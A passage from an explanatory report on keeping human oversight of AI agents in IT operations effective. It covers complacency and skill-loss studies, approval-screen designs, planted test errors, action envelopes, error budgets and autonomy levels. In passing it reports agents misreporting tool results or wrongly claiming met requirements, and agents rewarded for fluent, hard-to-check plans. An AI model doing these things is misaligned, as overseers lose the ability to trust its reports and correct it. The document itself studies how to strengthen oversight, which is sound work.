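Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that few of the 18 experiments used professional operators in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning had such operators through a research programme in Norway with a simulated nuclear control room. Their *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), subtitled "four studies on the road to disillusionment", lists experiments there going back to 1997.

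In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) used one of these experiments to test the trade-off directly. Expert crews ran test procedures on a plant's pressure relief system by hand or with a computerized procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. During the tests, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse and scored higher on situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

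Wickens and colleagues raise five objections. The most serious is that a valve failed rather than the procedure software, so the crews had reliable help throughout. The model predicts trouble when the help itself stops or misleads. The equivalent in the payment incident would be to break the database, leave the agent working, and conclude that engineers can cope with a failing agent.

The situation awareness test asked operators which plant readings mattered most at a given moment. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Similarly, an engineer who says "watch the memory on the payment servers" shows that she understands the service, but she may not know that memory is at 95%.

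They also object that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not reveal a trade-off between routine work and failures, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few. For example, if six of eight crews did worse with more automation, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time. Finally, the operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, as the model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this less weight because performance had not suffered.

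These are good objections to the claim that the study refutes the model, but they don't make the study evidence for the model. They also don't refute a broader argument that Jamieson and Skraaning make in a reply to another critic. They maintain that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers can't predict control-room performance by adding up laboratory results. The two sides were still arguing in 2024, when Skraaning and Jamieson examined airline accidents to work out what should count as an "automation failure" in an experiment.

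IT operations resembles each setting in some ways.

| | Laboratory experiments | Nuclear simulator | On-call IT operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Mostly not professional operators | Professional crews | Professionals, often alone at first |
| System | A few separate tasks | A plant whose parts interact | Services that interact and change every week |
| What failed | The automation | A valve, while the software kept working | Either, and sometimes both |
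| What people know beforehand | What they learned in a short practice | The plant, in depth | The service, in varying depth |

Engineers resemble the nuclear operators more than the laboratory participants, but the agent failures that worry people are more like those studied in the laboratory. The nuclear study is probably the better guide when a working agent helps an experienced engineer with an ordinary fault, and it showed no sign that more help does harm. The meta-analysis is more relevant when the agent is wrong or stops in the middle of a repair. The effect it found may be weaker in experts, but no study of nuclear crews described here tested that.

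### Losing the skill to do the work

Complacency can appear in 20 minutes, but skill loss takes much longer, and the laboratory studies were too short to detect it. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do ten minutes of manual work, ten minutes with one task automated, and ten more minutes of manual work. They found no sustained drop in performance when people returned to manual control. This suggests that short periods of automation do little harm to manual performance, but the finding can't be extended to an engineer who hasn't diagnosed a fault by herself since last year.

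The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without polyp-detection software at four centres in Poland, some in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

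A fall of a fifth in three months among experienced doctors would be alarming if it were all lost skill, but the study was an observational comparison of two periods, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. Even if the software caused the drop, the study doesn't establish how. Doctors who have grown used to a box appearing around each polyp may search the screen less actively when the boxes are gone, and this habit of attention might disappear after a week without the software. To call the drop skill loss, researchers would need to show that it persists when doctors know they have no help and are trying to compensate.

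A related problem is that people may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and those without it 67%, and the gap was largest on questions about debugging. Participants who used the assistant mainly to ask about concepts scored higher than those who had it write the code. The assistant did not make people significantly faster.

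This experiment was randomized, so it supports a causal claim more firmly than the colonoscopy study does. However, it covered only one session with one library, and participants were tested immediately afterwards. Both researchers were affiliated with Anthropic, which would benefit commercially from the opposite result. The findings suggest that a new engineer who lets the payment agent diagnose everything in her first year may finish the year without learning how the service fails. The experiment did not measure how quickly someone who already has diagnostic skills, like her senior colleague, might lose them.

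Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which developers who supervised coding agents became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and struggled to find even simple problems. The same research describes experts who relied too much on an agent when they worked in an unfamiliar programming language. An operations engineer faces a similar situation whenever an incident spreads from her own service into someone else's.

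There is very little direct evidence on whether operations engineers lose skills by using AI. The Nissist study compared engineers' times with and without an AI system, but didn't test what they could do alone after a year of using one. No published study appears to have tested engineers' unaided skills before and after their team adopted an operations agent. Claims that agents are or aren't eroding on-call engineers' skills are therefore extrapolated from studies of doctors and programmers.

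The extrapolation is plausible in one respect. People learn diagnosis by working through cases, and an agent that handles the routine ones removes most of the cases. The hard incidents still reach a person and may teach more, but they are rare and come when there is least time to learn. Some of what engineers forget won't matter, such as the syntax of a log query, which they can look up or get from the agent in a minute. It is much more serious if they can no longer tell a cause from a symptom.

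### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these mechanisms in one claim: "Oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that overseeing an agent requires critical judgement, situation awareness and knowledge of the work, and that long use of AI systems weakens all three. They present this as Bainbridge's irony applied to agents, and conclude that the way companies now build and deploy agents is making human oversight worse.

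Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they don't show that it has occurred in a deployed agent. Developers may train agents on human approval or judge them by it. If a tired overseer approves plans because they are fluent and easy to skim, the agent is rewarded for producing more of them, and such plans are harder to scrutinize. This can happen without anyone intending it. The loop also depends on what developers measure. If the payment team scores its agent on whether latency returned to target and stayed there, a tired overseer's approval doesn't raise the agent's score.

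The paper's central claim treats effects that last for different lengths of time as one. An engineer who misses an error late in a long watch will be fine after a break. One who checks less because the agent has been reliable may check more after its next visible mistake. Only the loss of skill leaves her less capable the following week, and it has the least evidence. The paper also cites brain recordings that showed less connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. Reduced effort would be expected to produce roughly the same result, so the recordings don't show that these people had lost an ability.

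The claim may also blame supervision for a loss of skill that delegation causes. The engineer loses practice because the agent does the diagnosing. She would lose it at least as fast if she didn't supervise the agent, since supervisors still see the evidence now and then. The loss is still a serious problem, because the people a company asks to oversee an agent are usually the ones who have handed their work to it.

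Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines and autocomplete. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent proposes actions that the person must authorize while a multi-step plan is already under way. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up, and cite research in which improving models' reasoning made them more likely to make up tools or misreport what a tool returned.

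Searching and authorizing are different tasks, but that doesn't settle whether people can learn to do the harder one. If they can, then with experience they should catch more planted errors and shift their attention towards riskier actions. There are some signs that attention shifts. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they look harder at riskier requests, and experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often. Neither finding shows that people catch more mistakes.

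Against this, the Claude Code experiment found that testers blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and the 2010 review found complacency in experts. In the founding experiment, participants whose automation had constant reliability did not adapt in two hours. But the faults they missed disappeared without a trace, so they could not learn from them. Adaptation is more likely where a missed mistake has obvious consequences. An engineer will watch the next rollback closely after a bad one stops payments, but if an agent blames the wrong service and latency happens to recover by itself, the ticket closes and she trusts the agent a little more.

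The objection is therefore fairly strong when applied to checking the agent's work, but weak when applied to loss of skill. An engineer can learn from experience which of the agent's actions deserve a close look, but getting better at deciding when to leave memory leaks to the agent won't teach her how to diagnose them.

A large operations team could test the disputed part by having comparable engineers spend six months either diagnosing faults by hand, supervising an agent that diagnoses them, or leaving the agent to work unsupervised. All the engineers would then diagnose the same unfamiliar faults with the agent switched off. If the supervisors did worse than those who had worked by hand but no worse than those who had left everything to the agent, delegation would be the cause. If the supervisors did worst of all, the strongest form of Mitchell and colleagues' claim would be right, and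 the company would be better off with fewer supervisors and more people who still do some of the work.

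## Interface techniques that reduce load and keep people attentive

The interface affects how much an engineer has to read and how carefully she reads it. Some techniques reduce her work, such as merging a hundred alerts into one message. Others add work to keep her attentive, such as asking for her own diagnosis before showing her the agent's. Much of the best evidence comes from outside IT operations, with alert filtering the main exception.

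### Grouping and filtering alerts

A grouping system shows the engineer one incident in place of many separate alerts, which saves her the work of sorting them. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at an unnamed internet company. In nine days, one of the company's gaming services produced 2.85 million alerts and 138 incidents, or about 20,700 alerts per incident.

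The system first removes noise. It creates a fake alert that fires every minute, then measures how closely each real alert resembles it, mainly by how often the two occur together. Engineers learn little from an alert that is almost always present, so the system hides it. A small model does this filtering because a language model would be too slow and expensive. A language model then reads the alerts that remain in each minute, along with company documents and old incident tickets, and decides whether anyone needs to act. If so, the engineer gets a message with up to five alerts, the suspected component, an explanation, a proposed repair and links to the documents.

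On a large gaming platform, the filter cut alerts from about 300,000 a day to 15,000. That is still about ten a minute, so engineers also need the summaries. In tests, the summaries were right about whether anyone had to act in 98.5% of cases and named the right component in 90.5%. Without the company's documents, these figures fell to 86.5% and 82.5%. The average time to recovery on the platform fell from 156 minutes to 21.

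The recovery figure comes from a before-and-after comparison by the system's own developers, with no control group, so other changes at the company may explain part of it. The filter may also hide alerts that matter. Its F1 score, which here combines critical alerts lost with noise let through, was 0.92, so it could have lost anywhere from none of the critical alerts to about 15% of them. Losing an alert does little harm if others report the same fault, but if it was the only one, the engineer gets no warning.

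Slow faults are a particular risk when filtering alerts. Yu and colleagues give a surge of alerts from scheduled nightly restarts as an example of noise. But if the payment servers run out of memory and restart every night, their alerts may look much the same, and the filter could hide the trend the team needs to see.

Filtering also leaves the bad alert rules in place, so the same system proposed changes to 1,174 rules. Engineers accepted 375 of them (32%). They accepted 81% of the proposals to merge duplicate rules but only 11% of those adding time-based conditions, such as silencing an alert during a daily spike. Engineers apparently trusted the software much more to spot redundancy than to predict when an alert wouldn't matter.

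### Summaries linked to their sources

An incident summary condenses logs and alerts into a short account, which saves reading time and helps engineers hand incidents over to each other. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, distinguishes extractive summaries, which select representative log lines, from abstractive ones, which describe events in new words. An abstractive summary is easier for a tired engineer to read, but it can include claims that the logs don't support.

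*SLS-Bench* (2026) tests language models on 90 tasks with synthetic logs based on real incident reports. The top models reconstructed incidents well in outline but were weaker on the detailed course of events and on backing their claims with evidence. In security operations, *DeepFaith* (2026) cites work by Kramer and colleagues, who found that fully automatic incident summaries often omitted key details and introduced errors, while summaries produced with human involvement were more reliable.

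An interface can attach the evidence to each claim. *Log-Insight* (2026) presents a diagnostic system whose reports list the exact figures behind every hypothesis. In one example, a server address appears in 15.3% of error logs and in none of the logs from successful requests. Engineers can check such a figure against the raw logs in under 30 seconds. They hesitated at first to act on the system's summaries, and said that being able to verify individual items made the reports usable.

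This shows that engineers accept linked summaries, but not that they catch more mistakes. A link confirms that a figure is real but not that it is the right figure to look at. In the payment incident, "Traffic from checkout has doubled" would pass the check and still send the engineer to the wrong team. She also can't follow a link to a fact that the summary leaves out.

### Showing detail on demand

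An agent's full record may run to dozens of steps. With detail on demand, the engineer first sees a short overview and then opens only the steps she wants to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested several overviews in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, did everyday tasks in a web browser, so the results apply to IT operations only by analogy.

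In the first study, participants used the existing interface, which lists every action with text and screenshots. They ran three tasks at once, including calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find, and only three of those participants noticed. Many participants called the record of actions long and repetitive.

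In the second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of three different summaries. The full record was always available.

| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers recognized | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification with links to screenshots | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
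| Specification | What the answer had to satisfy, and what the agent had assumed | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with its own set of tasks, which may explain part of the difference. The participants' reasons are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because the sequence of steps can look sensible even when the agent carried out one of them badly.

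For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record. Participants could click a requirement to jump to the relevant step and screenshot. A green check mark, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the averages Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

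| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers recognized | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time, all judgements | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
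| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found the same number of errors with the new interface as with the original. They found them about 40 seconds faster, but with so few participants this could be chance. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the original interface.

The change in confidence is more worrying, though it is barely statistically significant. With the original interface, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a right one, and a team could have used that difference to decide which cases to check again. With the new interface, the difference disappeared. Several of the researchers had helped build Magentic-UI, which makes this unflattering result more credible.

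The check marks may be partly to blame. The researchers prepared the displays by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green mark. An operations tool should show a check mark only when separate software has verified the claim. The list of assumptions looks more promising, since participants praised it and some used it to find errors. In the payment incident, the list might include "the old release can read tonight's payment records".

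### Reviewing finished work as one batch

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show everything it changed in a single diff. The engineer can then compare related changes and make one decision about them instead of many separate ones.

If an agent prepares new memory limits for 40 payment servers and sends a separate approval request for each, the operator may well approve the thirty-first without noticing that its limit is 8% instead of 80%. A diff that groups the 39 identical changes together makes the odd one obvious.

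Batch review is an untested proposal, and it suits only changes that the agent has not yet applied or that are easy to reverse. A batch review of 40 live restarts would come too late. Large batches also encourage skimming. The engineer needs to be able to reject single items, because if she can only accept or reject the whole batch, she may let one doubtful change through rather than discard 39 good ones.

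### Previewing a change

A preview combines the exact command with the current state of the system and a map of its dependencies. It shows the engineer what will change, the blast radius and how to undo the action, so she doesn't have to work all of this out in her head. The blast radius is most useful when stated in terms of the service, because "every card payment" means more to most people than "40 servers".

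No published evaluation appears to test whether previews help operations engineers catch bad changes. The closest evidence is the office-task experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which people approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw more of the relevant facts.

A preview is a prediction and can be wrong. The dependency map may leave out a refund service that another team launched last week. The preview may show "Rollback available" when the software can restore the program but not its data. The engineer may trust a detailed preview more than a bare command, so the preview should also list what the software could not check.

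### Showing rival causes and doubt

Zhao and colleagues want an agent to list rival explanations and to separate the facts it observed from the conclusions it drew. It should give the source and time of each fact and the uncertainty of each conclusion. An engineer who sees facts and conclusions separately can tell which statements are guesses and doesn't have to remember every hypothesis.

Without this separation, a better explanation can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. UXmatters' *UX Research Insights* (2025), an opinion article on automation in IT operations, recommends expanding the instruction "Restart service X now" to explain that response times have doubled, memory is at 98%, and a restart resolved 15 similar incidents.

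In the payment incident, all of this could be true even if the restart were the wrong fix. Each restart lowers latency for a while, so the fault produces the 15 apparent successes. The message contains only reasons to agree. The engineer would learn more from one contrary fact, such as "memory began to climb again after each restart", than from ten more supporting incidents.

The display can still omit the true cause. An engineer who sees three ranked explanations may choose among them without considering a fourth, so she needs an easy way to add her own.

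### Choosing when to interrupt

An agent can raise an urgent question at once and save the others for a natural pause. This protects the engineer's concentration, and questions on the same subject are quicker to answer together than spread over an hour. There is little direct evidence for this approach. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants welcomed clarifying questions, and two said they would like to get them in one interruption. The researchers did not test different timings.

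A reasonable rule is for the system to interrupt an engineer when waiting would do more harm than breaking her concentration. If her next pause is 15 minutes away, a question about which ticket to update can wait until then, but a rollback that is creating 50 duplicate payments a minute would create 750 in that time.

To apply the rule, the software needs to know how much harm an interruption or a delay would do, but Anthropic's engineers complained that their agents raised trivial and serious matters in the same tone. Delay does more harm if the agent carries on without an answer, because its later work then depends on a guess. A batch of questions should therefore state what the agent assumed in the meantime and what it would have to redo if the assumption was wrong.

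### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The techniques so far mostly try to make review easier. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that make people think harder, called cognitive forcing functions. Their analysis included 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and was wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

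Some participants worked without AI. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and one version also showed a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. Three other designs forced some reflection. In the first, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they had to click to see the suggestion. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for it.

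| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

On questions the AI got wrong, forced reflection helped people considerably, but people with no AI still did much better. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first works better than waiting. Adding a confidence percentage to an explanation had no clear benefit.

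Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The trade-off is milder in the averages. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but the differences in liking and trust were small enough to be chance. The clearer pattern was that people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A team that chooses its approval screen by asking engineers which one they prefer may therefore choose the one that reduces overreliance least.

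People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more on average, and only they clearly improved at getting both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI was wrong.

Forced reflection may also make people reject good advice. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67% with forced reflection. The difference may be due to chance. If it is real, and an agent is right 95% of the time, forced reflection is worthwhile only where following bad advice does more than about five times as much harm as rejecting good advice. Deleting payment records easily meets that condition, but restarting one server probably doesn't.

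For an operations team, the simplest version is a text box where the engineer types her own diagnosis, such as "new release, memory", before the tool reveals the agent's. If the agent then blames the database, she has a reason to open the memory graph. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such answers also create a record for later analysis. That record could show how well engineers diagnose faults unaided. It becomes worthless if people type "not sure" every time to get to the answer, which is likely if the tool asks about every routine restart.

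### Planting test errors

A planted error is a deliberately wrong request that looks like any other. Hsu and colleagues describe a version in which a tester occasionally inserts an incorrect proposal and intercepts it before it can run. In the payment service, the planted error might be a restart request whose target list includes the database. If the engineer approves it, the gate blocks the action and displays a notice that it was a test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that someone who misses an error could take a break, change tasks or get more training.

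Planting errors is the most direct way to measure attention because the team knows the right answer. But it takes many tests to learn much about one person. An engineer who catches five planted errors out of five could have a true catch rate of only 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the engineer catches 20 out of 20, that lower limit rises to 86%. Someone who approves a handful of changes a month will never see that many planted errors, so most teams would have to pool their results or use drills.

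Planted errors may also improve attention by making bad requests less rare, since people caught far more bad requests in the studies where such requests were common. Neither Hsu and colleagues nor Mitchell and colleagues tested this.

The technique can fail if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones or if engineers learn to recognize them. If most bad requests are tests, an engineer who rejects a real one may assume it was planted and not report it. The tool should therefore tell her immediately whether the request she rejected was a test. A test during a real outage delays recovery for customers, so it is safer to test during drills or quiet periods, although this doesn't show how carefully she reads requests under pressure.

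### Measuring how people review

A team can also check its existing logs for signs of careful review. Hsu and colleagues list approval times, edits and rejections among the possible signs. Mitchell and colleagues add whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise. All of these signals are ambiguous, and people can fake them.

| Signal | Possible sign of inattention | Innocent explanation | How to fake care |
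|---|---|---|---|
| Time to approve | Simple and complex requests take the same few seconds | She had already studied the change | Leave the window open before clicking |
| Edits and rejections | None for months | The agent's proposals are good | Reject a harmless request now and then |
| Evidence opened | She opens less of it for riskier actions | The graph is on her other screen | Open every link without reading |
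| Planted errors caught | She approves a wrong target | The test was unclear | Warn colleagues about the current test |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that a company could reuse the data in performance evaluations. They also warn of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people are rewarded for meeting it. The two risks reinforce each other, because an engineer whose bonus depends on her review times has the strongest reason to fake them.

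Hsu and colleagues use the measures to rate the agent's deployment instead of the reviewer. On their scale, a system counts as T2 only if people really review its actions. If the logs show reflexive approval, it counts as T3, whatever its settings, because the agent is in practice working without approval. This is a sensible use of imperfect data, though managers might still tell reviewers to slow down so that the system keeps its rating. A company could reduce that pressure by showing individual results only to the engineer concerned, reporting team totals to everyone else and keeping both out of decisions about pay.

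### An approval screen, before and after

The following example applies several of these techniques to the payment rollback. Its details are invented, and nobody has tested it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Roll back the payment service? | Reinstall release 41 on one of 40 payment servers, then stop and ask again |
| Reason | The latest release has a memory leak that is causing high latency | Observed at 2:58: memory has climbed since release 42, and latency rose before traffic. Inferred: the new cache has no limit |
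| Doubt | 94% confident | Unexplained: some slow database queries. Not checked: whether release 41 can read payments recorded since midnight |
| Harm if wrong | Not shown | About one in 40 card payments at first, and all of them if the rollback continues |
| What else changes | Not shown | Removes two other changes, including a format that a partner bank has required since midnight |
| Undo | "Reversible" | Reinstalling release 42 takes four minutes, but payments already sent to a bank may be lost |
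| Alternative | Not shown | Turn off the new cache, restart the servers in small groups and keep release 42 |
| Buttons | Approve, reject | Check the payment records first, try one server, edit, use the alternative, reject this action, reject this diagnosis |

The engineer can answer the first screen in two seconds. Nothing on it is necessarily false, but if she doesn't know about the bank's deadline, she has no reason to say no. The second screen shows the deadline and a better repair, and would take her perhaps half a minute to read.

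Much of the new screen saves her effort, because she no longer has to look up the release's other changes or estimate how many customers a mistake would affect. The line about payment records deliberately adds effort by showing her an open question, with a button to answer it before anything runs. The screen has no confidence percentage or green check marks. The two kinds of rejection let her tell the agent whether to find a safer way to do the same thing or to reconsider the cause.

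The main weakness of a list of assumptions is that the agent may not identify everything it failed to check. Two participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study were suspicious when the list was short or empty, but others may find a short list reassuring. The payment team could partly solve this by writing a few fixed questions for every rollback, such as whether the old release can read the new records. Separate software would then answer each question or mark it as unchecked.

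### When to remove effort and when to add it

An interface that saves engineers effort gives them more time to think, but they may not use it that way. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new interface made people somewhat faster and more confident but didn't help them find more errors. Requiring more effort can improve engineers' judgement, but it leaves them less time for other work. When an engineer is already busy, even 20 extra seconds per request can make her queue grow without limit.

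The same screen can use techniques that reduce load and techniques that keep engineers attentive if they apply to different parts of the task. Software should do as much of the collecting, sorting and looking up as possible. The interface should require deliberate effort only when the engineer makes a judgement, and only for requests where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, the engineer knows enough to catch it, and the service can wait.

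| Action | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| Restart one unhealthy server | No extra step, and usually no request |
| Change alert thresholds on 40 servers | One batch, with unusual changes at the top |
| Roll back a release while payments are failing | A full preview and one server first, but no written diagnosis |
| Delete old payment records next Tuesday | Her own judgement first, then the agent's, with time to check both |

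Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault is harder to design for, because the engineer must think independently when time is short. One option is to show her the raw alert and ask what she would check first while the agent spends its first two minutes collecting graphs and recent releases. She then forms her own view before the agent's diagnosis appears, without delaying the repair.

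## Setting policy for what automation may do

An approval screen helps only with actions that someone has decided need human approval. The policy setter makes that decision, usually weeks or months before the incident it applies to. For the payment service, the policy setter might be the head of payments, advised by the on-call engineers.

She sets the payment service's SLO, sets limits on what the agent may do, and names the person accountable for what it does within those limits. Every month she audits a sample of the agent's actions, and she revises the rules when the sample or an incident shows a problem.

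Ghanem reserves some decisions for people, however capable the software becomes. These include changing the requirements or an action envelope, accepting the remaining risk, replacing a model, disabling a control and signing off an incident. The agent may draft any of these changes, but an envelope would not limit an agent that could approve a wider one for itself.

### Rules, goals and utility functions

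*An Artificial Intelligence Perspective on Autonomic Computing Policies* (Kephart and Walsh, 2004) distinguished three kinds of policy for self-managing systems. An action policy specifies what to do in a given situation. A goal policy describes an acceptable result and leaves the software to work out how to achieve it. A utility policy assigns a value to every possible state of the system, so that the software can compare the results of different actions.

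| Policy | Example for the payment service | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Action | If a payment server has used over 95% of its memory for five minutes, restart it | The restart happens even if a colleague needs the data in memory |
| Goal | Answer 99% of payment requests within 300 milliseconds | Software could meet the goal by quickly rejecting most payments |
| Utility | Each completed payment is worth 1 point and each duplicate costs 50 | The best action depends on the numbers |

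Suppose a rollback would complete 30,000 payments in the next half hour but create 700 duplicates, while turning off the cache and restarting the servers in small groups would complete 24,000 and create none. If each completed payment adds one point and each duplicate subtracts 50, the rollback scores 30,000 − 50 × 700 = −5,000 and the slower repair scores 24,000. If each duplicate subtracted only 5 points, the rollback would score 26,500 and be the better choice. The choice changes at a penalty of about 8.6 points, but the head of payments may never have worked out what a duplicate costs the company.

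Slides from IBM Research (2011) suggest deriving such values from service agreements, people's stated preferences or simple templates. Kephart (2005), in *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges*, gave an example in which administrators set a target response time and an importance for each class of customer. The software turned these settings into utility functions and used them to divide 20 servers between two installations, giving nine to one and eleven to the other. Administrators can supply these numbers more easily than a complete utility function, though they can still get them wrong.

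Policies can also conflict. *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart, 2005) describes a database that has to answer a set number of queries a minute and also back itself up every 24 hours. One part of the software calculates that the queries need 25% more bandwidth, while another calculates that the backup has to start immediately at high priority. Because the two requests are expressed in different terms, the software may not detect that it can't satisfy both.

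It makes sense to give an operations agent both a goal and limits on how it may achieve it. The goal specifies what to restore, and the limits, or action envelope, prevent the agent from restoring latency by rejecting payments or deleting data.

### What an action envelope contains

A policy such as "The agent may roll back payment releases" is too vague to enforce. Bilal and colleagues propose an "operational assurance contract" that links each level of authority to permitted tools, required evidence, independent gates, execution budgets, duties for rollout and rollback, and audit requirements. A contract for the payment rollback might contain the following terms, which add an owner and an expiry date to their list.

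| Part | Payment rollback |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Reinstall the previous release on the 40 listed payment servers |
| Required evidence | Memory or errors began to rise after the release, and latency rose before traffic |
| Independent gate | Separate software confirms that the old release can read current payment records |
| Execution budget | One rollback a day |
| Rollout | One server first, then four at a time |
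| Stop and call a person | Failed payments rise, or latency has not recovered after 15 minutes |
| Audit | A person reads the record of every rollback for three months, then a sample |
| Owner and expiry | The head of payments; the permission ends after 90 days unless she renews it |

The execution budget is easy to leave out. Without it, an agent limited to four servers at a time could still change all 40 within minutes and then do it again.

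Software outside the agent has to enforce these limits. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose writing an application's permitted behaviour into a specification that two components enforce. One checks the agents' interactions with tools and data, and the other controls whether the application may add agents or change permissions while it runs. They built a prototype of selected parts, which shows that such controls are feasible but not that they prevent outages.

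### Limiting automation with an error budget

A team can use an error budget to decide when to stop automatic changes. For a 99.9% availability target over 30 days, the budget is 43.2 minutes of complete failure. A partial failure uses less, so if one payment in ten fails for 20 minutes, the failure uses two minutes of the budget, assuming even traffic.

Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* halts all changes and releases, except urgent fixes and security patches, once a service has exceeded its error budget over the previous four weeks. A team can apply the same rule to its agents. Suppose a service has a budget of 43.2 minutes of downtime over 30 days. A faulty release stops all payments for 20 minutes and, a week later, a bad automatic rollback stops them for 22, leaving 1.2 minutes. If another failure lasts longer than that, automatic changes stop, and the agent can only investigate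 and prepare repairs for an engineer to approve. Automatic changes resume when the older failures drop out of the 30-day period.

A total halt would also stop automatic repairs, possibly during an outage. The policy should therefore exempt a few small, well-tested actions, such as restarting one unhealthy server. It should still stop all optional changes, such as moving servers to save money.

A team can also use the budget to decide whether an action may run. If *f* is the share of payments that a wrong action would block and *t* is the number of minutes the team needs to notice and undo it, the action puts *f* × *t* minutes of the budget at risk. If *t* is 22, rolling back all 40 servers at once risks 22 minutes, while starting with one server risks 22/40, or 0.55 minutes. With 15 minutes of budget left, the policy would block the first plan and allow the second. This is a rule of thumb,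 not a published standard, and it works only if the agent waits for the first server's result before continuing.

Availability doesn't measure some kinds of harm. A duplicate payment may count as a success, and so may a payment whose record the agent later deletes. So a team can't use an error budget to decide whether an agent may delete data or open a firewall. An empty budget also doesn't prove that the agent performed badly, because a power failure could have used it up. Even then, it's reasonable to stop automatic changes, because customers have already had as much failure as the company agreed to accept.

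### Choosing a level for each action

Five criteria cover most of what the policy setter needs to consider.

- **Reversibility:** can the team undo the action, how quickly, and has anyone tried?
- **Blast radius:** how much could a wrong action harm?
- **Time available:** would waiting for a person do more damage than a mistake?
- **Novelty:** has the team seen this fault and this repair together before?
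- **Reviewer capacity:** will someone who understands the action have time to examine it?

The levels in this table are those of Zhao and colleagues' scale, with approval at L3 and independent action inside an envelope at L4.

| | Restart one server | Roll back a release | Change a firewall rule | Delete a database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Back in minutes, though the contents of memory are lost | Good, unless the old release can't read new records | Good if the rule expires by itself | None without a tested copy that the agent can't reach |
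| Blast radius | One payment in 40 | Every payment, if it reaches all servers | From one address to every customer | Every payment and its history |
| Time available | Minutes | Minutes, while payments fail | Seconds in an attack, days for planned work | Days |
| Novelty | Routine | Familiar repair, new release | Often new, and an attacker may have shaped the evidence | Rare |
| Reviewer capacity | Too many requests for careful approval | Enough for one request | Needs a network engineer | Enough time for two people to check |
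| Suitable level | L4, with an alert after repeated restarts | L4 if the records are compatible and one server goes first; otherwise L3 | L4 for briefly blocking one address; L3 for everything else | L2: the agent investigates and people delete |

The strictest criterion should decide the level of control, because an average would let four favorable answers outweigh the fact that nobody can restore the data. A shortage of reviewers justifies narrowing or postponing an action, but never running an irreversible one without approval.

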